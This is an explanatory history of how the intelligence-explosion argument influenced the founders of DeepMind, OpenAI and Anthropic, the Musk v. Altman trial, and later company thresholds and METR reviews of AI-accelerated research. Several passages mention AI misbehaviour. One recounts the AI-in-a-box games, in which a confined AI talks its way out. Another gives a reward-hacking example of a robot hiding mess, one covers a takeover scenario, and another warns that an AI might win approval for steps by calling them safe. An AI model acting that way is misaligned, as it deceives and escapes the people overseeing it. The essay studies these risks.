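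According to *Book Review*, a Substack summary of Mallaby's book, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hassabis knew that Thiel was a strong chess player, so he talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight, which have the same nominal value but different strengths. Mallaby said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that this conversation took place at the conference and that Thiel then invited Hassabis to his house the next day for the real pitch. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which draws on The New York Times, places the chess conversation at a party at Thiel's house.

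Mallaby says Thiel put in $2 million for half the company, while Hodson says DeepMind raised £2 million, of which £1.4 million came from Thiel. At the exchange rate of the time, £1.4 million was about $2.2 million, so the two roughly agree on how much Thiel invested. But Mallaby exaggerates when he says nobody else was crazy enough to invest, because Hodson's figures leave £600,000 from other people. Mallaby himself interviewed David Gammon, a financier who nearly invested and thought there was "a deeply religious aspect to AGI".

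Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given a lot of money to work on AI risk, corrected another simplification, an online post's statement that he and Thiel funded DeepMind. Tallinn replied that he had not taken part in the first round, series A. His fund had invested in series B and C and ended up with about 1% of the company, so he called the sentence "moderately misleading". The post's author agreed that it made the two men look like the main backers from the start, and changed it. The original wording was loosely true and made a neater story, in which a man worried about AI risk helps to launch the first big AI laboratory, and later writers could easily have repeated it if Tallinn had not corrected it.

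### DeepMind without the argument

Hassabis was interested in AI long before he met Legg. In 1988 he wrote a program for his home computer that played the board game Othello and beat his younger brother, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI*. As a teenager he wrote the software for *Theme Park*, a computer game that sold more than five million copies. His employer then offered him over a million dollars in today's money to stay, but he went to Cambridge to study computer science. According to UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine*, he read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* there in 1994 and decided that formal logic alone would not be enough to build intelligence. He later founded a games company, Elixir, and when it failed he took a doctorate in neuroscience.

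Some of this comes from Hassabis's own memories, but the games and the degrees are on public record. They make it likely that he would have tried to build general AI even if he had never heard of an intelligence explosion. Fiction influenced him, but the novel his biographer stresses is Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game*, about a child prodigy who saves the world. *Book review*, on Less Wrong, describes him as identifying powerfully with its hero. The novel may have strengthened his sense of mission, but its plot does not involve machines that design better machines.

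In keeping with this background, DeepMind's early researchers taught neural networks to play Atari games, and none of them set out to write a seed AI. Games were Legg's idea as well as Hassabis's. Legg's Halloween talk had covered a version of AIXI that learned to play Pac-Man, and in 2011 he said that human-level AI would be close when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from what it perceives and carry its understanding from one to another. Legg's belief in a date for human-level AI was part of his reason to start DeepMind, though for Hassabis such a belief was at most an encouragement.

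The argument had more effect on DeepMind's funding. In the late 1990s, when Hassabis was trying to fund Elixir, a London venture capitalist offered him a job as a currency trader. DeepMind had no product in 2010, but Thiel was willing to invest because he already believed in what it was trying to build. His partners did not share this belief and eventually stopped investing. Thiel wanted the singularity to come sooner, so its promise attracted DeepMind's first large investment, even though the investment came through a network run by people who were worried about the danger.

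Without that network, Hassabis would probably have had to start DeepMind later, perhaps by two or three years. After an image-recognition model called AlexNet started a scramble for AI researchers in 2012, a company like DeepMind could have raised money on ordinary commercial grounds. But it would have faced more rivals and might not have had its early lead.

The founders' concern with safety owes most to Legg. TIME reports that he led DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety and raised the risks with job applicants to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, who became chief operating officer, said her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future. The history of the atomic bomb also gave Hassabis cause for worry. He told Mallaby that DeepMind's first office was near the crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and he called the company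 the new Manhattan Project. When he sold it to Google in 2014, he bargained for a committee to oversee how its AI was used. He might have asked for something similar without Legg, but in the early 2010s it would have been unusual for a games designer and neuroscientist to set up a research team on controlling superintelligence.

Legg pressed ahead despite his concern. He told Less Wrong in 2011 that safety was "a bit of a chicken and egg issue", because nobody could make a system safe without knowing how it would work. That is a reasonable point about research, and it also justifies building the system first. In the same interview he said that awareness of the risk was too low, but that an arms race could follow if large companies or governments began to panic in secret. In 2015, fear of what Google might do with DeepMind helped bring about OpenAI, DeepMind's first serious rival.

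## How the argument reached the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's founding is much better documented than DeepMind's because its founders later fell out and went to court. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, launched OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. Musk gave it at least $38 million, left its board in 2018 after a struggle for control, and sued Altman and others in 2024 for abandoning the non-profit mission. The case came to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the exhibits, which include private emails going back to 2015.

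The emails were written at the time, while the testimony was given eleven years later in a suit for up to $150 billion. But each side chose which emails to present. While preparing its defence, OpenAI (2024) published one from 20 November 2015 in which Musk doubted the non-profit structure and preferred an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it. In another email that month, which The Verge includes, Musk proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", a type of American charity. Either email alone would mislead readers about what he wanted.

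### What Musk and Altman had read

Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter on 3 August 2014, about a month after it came out in Britain. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reprints that post and another in which Musk hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". (A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main software.) According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*, he also recommended Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, the book that made Good's change of mind public, so he had probably come across Good's argument in two books. He was already worried before *Superintelligence* appeared. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, and he mentioned the *Terminator* films.

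In the first days of January 2015, Musk met many of the people behind the argument at a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, had invited several dozen people. A group photograph shows Musk with Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson, Vinge, DeepMind's three founders and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who became one of OpenAI's founders that year. The organisers published an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and within two weeks Musk had pledged $10 million to fund it. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute at about $1 million each, so Musk's pledge was about five times their combined annual budgets.

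Altman set out his views in two blog posts early in 2015. In the first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought a machine could wipe people out without hating them, because the resources people need would be useful for most goals, and he recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. He also thought it was hard to say whether superhuman AI was ten years away or a hundred, because recursive self-improvement was "a powerful force". Progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical".

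Altman's mathematics doesn't support that last claim. He called progress a "double exponential" on the grounds that people improve programs and computers exponentially and self-improving software will also improve itself exponentially. But multiplying two exponentials only produces a faster exponential. If hardware doubles AI's ability every two years and software does the same, its ability doubles every year and never goes vertical. A true double exponential requires the doubling time to keep shrinking. The feedback in Good's argument might cause that, but Altman did not explain how.

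In his second post, reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, Altman called for regulation. He suggested that beyond a certain point, developers should work only on computers with no network connection, and self-improving software should need human approval for each round of changes. He doubted that these measures would prevent anything but accidents, and cited the "AI-in-a-box thought experiments". These were role-playing games in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded some of his opponents to let him out.

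Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts. They included Muehlhauser, who was still running MIRI, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Altman singled out Dario Amodei ("especially Dario"), who co-founded Anthropic six years later. Altman's thanks, his praise for Bostrom, and his use of Yudkowsky's example make the older argument's influence on him one of the best documented in this history.

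### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

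A month later Altman sent a plan for a laboratory that would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Under the plan, five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology when the right course was not obvious. Musk answered, "Agree on all." In October Altman suggested a safety board to act as a "second key" before the laboratory released anything dangerous. In November, The Verge reports, Musk suggested the name "Freemind" to contrast with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", an allusion to *The Lord of the Rings*. He wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief".

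None of the published emails from 2015 mentions self-improving AI. The founders were worried about a conclusion Bostrom had drawn from the intelligence explosion, that whoever builds the first superintelligence could control the world. People can fear that without expecting an explosion, as they might fear any sufficiently powerful weapon. But the omission is only weak evidence that self-improvement was unimportant to the founders, because the emails are mostly about money, staff and governance, and Altman had written publicly about self-improvement a few months earlier.

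The mechanism came up three weeks after the launch, when Demis Hassabis of DeepMind emailed Musk to criticise OpenAI's plan to share its research. Earlier releases of the email blacked out the sender's name, but the trial exhibit revealed it. Hassabis linked to *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on the blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander imagined a nuclear bomb that was as easy to build as a Model T car but would blow up half the world if its maker got any detail wrong. In his scenario, the elites fear that one country might monopolise the bomb, so they send instructions to every household, and the world is destroyed within a week.

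Altman had already defended openness in an interview that Alexander quotes in his post *Should AI Be Open* (Future of Life Institute copy). Altman argued that many AIs would together restrain the occasional bad actor, much as most people do now. Alexander complained that both sides talked about who would "use" a superintelligence "as if it were a microwave".

Altman's defence works only if takeoff is slow enough for many systems of similar ability to keep one another in check. In a fast takeoff, openness would only increase the number of people who might carelessly start one.

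Musk forwarded the message on 2 January 2016, and Sutskever replied within an hour. He wrote that the post was about a "hard takeoff", and that if one happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk agreed, answering "Yup".

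This exchange is the clearest evidence of the argument in OpenAI's early papers, because it has a date, a named source and a term that Vinge and the mailing lists had used years earlier. Sutskever treated a possible hard takeoff as a reason to publish less, but he did not suggest working more slowly.

In June 2017 he described a different runaway process, in an update that OpenAI later published. AI agents that compete with one another always face opponents of about their own ability, so they have to become more intelligent "without bound". One of his examples was a group of simulated robots that learned by wrestling. Such agents improve by practising rather than by redesigning themselves. The process can also stop, because two programs that have learned to play noughts and crosses perfectly have nothing left to learn from each other.

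### What the founders said in court

Musk gave the jury a simpler explanation, testifying that "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (Aaj News) gives a longer version, in which Musk asks what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page, a co-founder of Google, replies that this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk then thought about what the opposite of Google would be and decided on an open-source non-profit.

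Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls this an "oft-told story", and the quarrel it describes probably happened. Tegmark heard the two men argue and described the insult in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, years before the lawsuit. It is less likely that the insult led to OpenAI. Musk testified that the conversation took place in 2015, and The New York Times has placed it at his birthday party that summer. His birthday is 28 June, and by then Altman had already proposed the laboratory and Musk had agreed to the detailed plan. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the quarrel to 2013, which would put it before the proposal but leave two years between the insult and the laboratory.

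Other parts of the testimony agree with the emails. Musk said in court that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*, and both founders had written much the same in 2015. Ruwitch's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI. Altman's 2015 plan fits this, though it gave the final decision to only five people. In court he used the principle against Musk, but concern about Musk's control does not appear in the emails until September 2017, when Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, warned Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

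Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk's side was paying $5,000 an hour as an expert witness, came closest to the older argument in the reported testimony. He said that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and a growing lead, which is similar to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle why the founders had acted. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The advisory jury reached its finding in two hours, and the judge accepted it on 18 May, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for it. Musk vowed to appeal, according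 to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the same post, reprinted in Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023), he said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

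By then Yudkowsky was warning that AGI would probably kill everyone, and he had written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival", so the compliment was also a taunt. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* repeats the credit without suggesting that it was a taunt.

Altman's claim about DeepMind is fair, since Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Thiel. His claim about OpenAI is harder to confirm. Yudkowsky's name does not appear in the published emails from 2015, and in December 2022 he said that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met. Altman's 2015 posts show that he knew some of Yudkowsky's ideas, but Altman could have got them from Bostrom's book or from Muehlhauser, so Yudkowsky's influence was probably real but mostly indirect. The only evidence that Yudkowsky was "critical" to OpenAI's founding is Altman's own statement, made more than seven years afterward.

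### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Dario Amodei trained as a physicist and was working on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu when Altman thanked him. He moved to Google and then to OpenAI, where he led research. He left at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that they had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they opposed commercial products. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. Amodei was describing a rival company, and no court has yet released emails that could confirm or contradict his account.

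The group's technical papers are a better guide to what they took from the older argument. While at Google, Amodei published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Chris Olah and other colleagues. The paper uses a cleaning robot to explain five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it to avoid vases. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might hide the mess instead of cleaning it. Its owner cannot check every decision, so it has to learn from limited supervision. It should try different ways of mopping, but without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. What it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

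None of these problems requires a machine that improves itself. The paper cites Bostrom and MIRI, and acknowledges that MIRI had worked on some of the same issues, though more philosophically and with little attention to modern machine learning. It argues that discussing accidents in terms of existing techniques is more productive than discussing extreme scenarios. It keeps the older argument's concern that a capable machine might pursue the wrong goal, but leaves out the intelligence explosion. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute's research programme, which Musk had largely paid for after Puerto Rico.

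Anthropic's founders based their expectation of rapid progress on scaling laws, which Good had not considered. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, measured how a language model's error in predicting text falls when it is trained with more computing power. Kaplan, McCandlish and two of their co-authors later co-founded Anthropic. The paper found that the error is roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used, so ten times as much computing power reduces the error by about 11%. The trend held over many orders of magnitude. It predicts steady improvement as long as developers can keep multiplying computing power, even if humans do all the research.

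In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic used such trends to argue that very capable AI might arrive soon, and that researchers have to study the most advanced models to learn how to make them safe. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei rejected the idea that superior intelligence would build on itself and transform the world within days, arguing that experiments, hardware and human institutions would slow it down. His view is closer to Hanson's side of the 2008 debate than to Yudkowsky's. But Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in 2021, credits Yudkowsky's writing with persuading him of the danger.

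### Did the warnings speed up the race?

The physicist Michael Nielsen has suggested that one of the largest effects of concern about AI risk was to help create DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up AI in general. Alexander Berger, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, repeated this in an interview without endorsing it, and said he had not seen people in the effective altruism community grapple with it much. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

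The emails support Nielsen's suggestion in OpenAI's case. Altman reasoned that nobody could stop AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google built it first. Vinge had argued in 1993 that AI couldn't be stopped, as a reason not to ban it. Altman's preference for a different builder also assumes that the newcomer is more trustworthy than the leader, which people easily believe about themselves. Altman and Musk believed they were more trustworthy than Google. Anthropic's founders apparently came to see themselves as more trustworthy than OpenAI, and so did Musk when he started his own company, xAI, in 2023, with each new laboratory giving the existing ones another reason to hurry.

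The warnings also made hiring cheaper for OpenAI. It first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year plus stock, while one of them had an oral offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook. On launch day, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was preparing huge counter-offers, and the next day OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000. Even after the raise, it paid far less than the Facebook offer. In January 2018, Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". A purely commercial laboratory would have had more trouble hiring the same team.

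But companies had plenty of other reasons to pursue AI. Google started its Brain research group in 2011, Facebook opened a laboratory in 2013, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Google researchers working on translation did not need Good's argument to invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. The next year, Google submitted 83 papers to a leading machine-learning conference, while the top universities submitted 20 to 30 each.

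The warnings probably affected when the race began more than whether it happened. Without fear of superintelligence, OpenAI would probably not have existed in 2015, because that fear was the reason Musk and Altman gave each other for starting it. Sutskever and others might well have founded a similar company later for scientific or commercial reasons. Without OpenAI, the public race might have started a year or more later. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had kept it from general use.

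Some people who care about AI risk accept that the warnings sped up AI development but still think the outcome is better. They argue that without founders who worried about safety, companies or financial firms with little interest in it would have owned the leading laboratories. Some evidence supports this. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, Legg and Amodei, published a method for training AI on human judgements of its behaviour. Developers now use versions of it to make models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It also helped make ChatGPT useful enough to become a mass product, which intensified the race.

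A founder's early fears are also a poor guide to what a company will do later. The judge remarked that Musk, despite the risks he described, was "creating a company that is in the exact same space". In 2015, Altman wanted a human to approve every round of software self-improvement. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that scientists were already two or three times more productive with AI, and looked ahead to doing a decade's research in a year, or even a month.

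## How self-improvement became a laboratory goal and a safety threshold

Altman's 2025 hope of fitting a decade's research into a year requires enough capable AI systems to do the work of a laboratory's staff, but not a program that rewrites itself. When companies discuss RSI today, they usually mean this kind of automated AI research. It faces different obstacles from Yudkowsky's seed AI, and outsiders have a better chance of measuring it.

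### A research staff made of copies

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They ask readers to imagine one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and then 10,000 copies of it working around the clock.

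That is nominally a million researchers, yet they go on to consider only a tenfold speed-up and don't explain the difference. Presumably many of the copies would duplicate one another's work or wait for experiments to finish, an assumption built into the growth models.

Hendrycks and his co-authors present the recursion as a refinement of RSI, which they describe as "a single AI editing itself". That is Yudkowsky's version, but they name Turing and Good as the forerunners and write that Good warned of a machine that could redesign itself. Yudkowsky's institute and El Louadi described Good in the same way, which suggests that these writers see him partly through Yudkowsky's work. The refinement is closer to Good's original idea than Yudkowsky's version is.

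Replacing one machine with many copies also fixes the weakness in Good's definition, which compared the machine with a single person. Ten thousand copies form a team, so the argument no longer depends on one machine outperforming a whole laboratory.

The scenario *AI 2027* tells a similar story month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with four co-authors, including Scott Alexander, whose post on openness had circulated among OpenAI's founders in January 2016. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming and then its research. At one point it runs 200,000 copies of a model, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. Progress is only about four times as fast, because coding is only part of research and experiments still need computing power. Later models also choose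 experiments better, and by the autumn of 2027 a year's worth of algorithmic progress takes about a week. In one ending AI wipes out humanity, and in the other the company slows down and keeps control.

A staff of copies also avoids a difficulty with seed AI. Zhang and colleagues argue that a program can fully improve itself only if it can recover and modify an adequate description of itself. For a language model, that description would include its parameters, and they find no evidence that current models can do this. But human engineers cannot read a model's parameters like a program either. They change the data, the algorithm or the code, train a successor and test it. AI systems can work the same way, so their limited self-knowledge need not stop automated AI research, though it may leave everyone unsure why the successor behaves as it does.

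Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a recursion to tempt states because even a non-explosive one could put a country years ahead. They expect rivals who feared this to sabotage the project covertly at first, through hackers or through well-placed or extorted insiders. If that failed, the rivals would openly attack data centres. They call the resulting stalemate "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The comparison holds only if rivals can tell when a recursion has begun. Satellites can find a large data centre, but from outside, one full of automated researchers would look much like one serving customers, so rivals would need spies or inspectors.

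They also claim that losing control would be "highly likely and the default" if people started a full-speed recursion with today's safeguards. Their best reason is that nobody can safely rehearse its later stages, which justifies caution but doesn't establish how likely the loss of control is. They contrast the double-digit risks that rival states might accept with the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, which was three chances in a million of igniting the atmosphere.

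### From speculation to business plan

At a 2017 meeting in Asilomar, California, a stranger seriously asked the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer when the intelligence explosion would happen. Conitzer recalls that academics at the meeting avoided such speculation because earlier overpromising had damaged AI research's reputation. Nine years later, he lists four companies working on recursive self-improvement: Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. Recursive's website promises "safe, self-improving superintelligence". Ricursive Intelligence, founded by Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who had worked at Google on using AI to design chips, is pursuing the hardware loop that Solomonoff wrote equations for in 1985.

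The large laboratories have similar plans. Field and colleagues report that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called automating scientific discovery one of the company's main priorities. In October 2025 Altman announced target dates of September 2026 for an intern-level AI research assistant and March 2028 for a true automated AI researcher. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public as making "closing the loop" its core business plan. He also reads it as Anthropic telling investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Mowshowitz, a blogger who expects RSI to go badly, is the one who calls this plan "recursive self-improvement".

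In "When AI Builds Itself", a 2026 post that Conitzer quotes, Anthropic argued that recursive improvement alone would not immediately change industry or society. More intelligence, for example, cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Amodei had made the same argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*. In the 2026 post, Anthropic also encouraged people to work out how to slow or pause the technology.

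Researchers now discuss the subject openly too. Field and colleagues mention a 2026 workshop called "AI with Recursive Self Improvement" at a leading machine-learning conference, which they identify as ICML. Another workshop, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, led to the report *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues. It describes a split between observers who see AI's growing part in research as a sign that full automation is coming and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, is among the people the report lists.

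In October 2026, Conitzer attended an event where the safety non-profit FAR.AI asked a working group to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. One member could not imagine a reasonable list and dropped out. The rest filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

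Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because people were imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI, others an AI that runs factories and robots, and others an AI whose reasons nobody could follow. The group also had trouble agreeing on what counts as recursive self-improvement. If people's only role is to approve each step, they may approve steps they don't understand because the AI tells them the steps are safe. Altman's 2015 proposal that a human should approve each round of self-improvement has the same weakness.

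The start-ups' names show how far the vocabulary has spread, but they are weak evidence that the companies got their goal from Good or Yudkowsky. Researchers and engineers are expensive and scarce, so a company that owns a model able to write software has an obvious reason to use it on its own work. Laboratories would probably have automated much of their research even if nobody had described an intelligence explosion. The older argument has more influence on whether they treat that automation as dangerous.

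### Three companies' thresholds

That concern appears in the laboratories' safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities each company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI made "AI self-improvement" one of three categories to track, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. Google DeepMind set two levels for machine-learning research in its Frontier Safety Framework, which it revised in September 2025. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach a single threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

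| Company | The threshold | What the company plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Put strong security controls in place |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
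| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Tighten security and review the safety case before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost | The same, with stricter security |
| Anthropic, by replacement | A model could stand in for all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Monitor AI development closely, test alignment and safeguards, and publish risk reports |
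| Anthropic, by pace | One year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate, partly because of AI | The same |

All three companies define the threshold by changes in research, not by whether a program rewrites its own code, but they differ greatly in how much change they require. Doubling the pace of research would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's "Critical" level, the only one in the table that requires a halt. The companies could therefore respond quite differently to the same rate of progress.

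A forecasting researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes from the abstract intelligence explosion risk". Anthropic's definition is based on pace, which is fairly easy to measure, but a single doubling can come from a process that then levels off. To address this, Anthropic also requires that the trend, if continued, would probably bring still greater acceleration. This requirement is the part of the definition closest to Good's argument and the hardest to check.

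OpenAI uses the phrase "recursively self improving" without crediting anyone, Google DeepMind gives no source for the idea, and Anthropic names no earlier source in the passages of its policy that Zinner quotes. These omissions are weak evidence about influence, because companies write these documents as rules, and by 2025 the phrase was so common that few people would have thought to cite it.

The careers of people at the companies are better evidence. Allan Dafoe, who helped introduce Google DeepMind's framework in 2024, had led AI governance research at Bostrom's Oxford institute. Holden Karnofsky, one of the people Altman thanked in 2015, joined Anthropic in 2025 and worked on its safety policy. Both knew the older argument well long before they joined. The argument could have reached the frameworks through people like them, but their careers don't show who wrote the clauses on self-improvement.

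### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders examine its evidence on automated research more closely than its rivals have. The first results came in May 2026, when METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of such research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

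Two months later, a note by METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Research output need not have grown as much, because researchers also choose questions, run experiments and interpret results. Suppose that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that a standard economic formula, Cobb-Douglas, describes how coding and the other work combine. Output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Every model in the note gave a factor above 2, assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before. If AI writes longer code or code that matters less, the true gain is smaller.

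METR then studied Anthropic from inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Its only compensation was free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

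METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the two figures might differ because earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's models, or because those models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

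METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Progress is at 1.9 times the old rate, and on the simplest reading AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

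Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The evaluators could still publish their broad conclusions. They also warn that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

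The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear answers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits this limit when it summarizes an Associated Press story, and reports only that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. The limit matters because choosing good research questions has no clear answer to score, and many researchers expect it to be the last part of the job that AI masters.

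Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged the result to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*. METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Their surprise makes confirmation bias a less likely explanation for METR's result. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. One change of pace cannot support that extrapolation, because growth could keep accelerating or settle at a faster rate.

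### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's public position changed within weeks. According to Zinner, its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, which was meant to give early warning. METR calculated that the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold.

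Zinner compares three versions of Anthropic's share prospectus. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on observations of current models. Anthropic had written on 9 November, in the documentation for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

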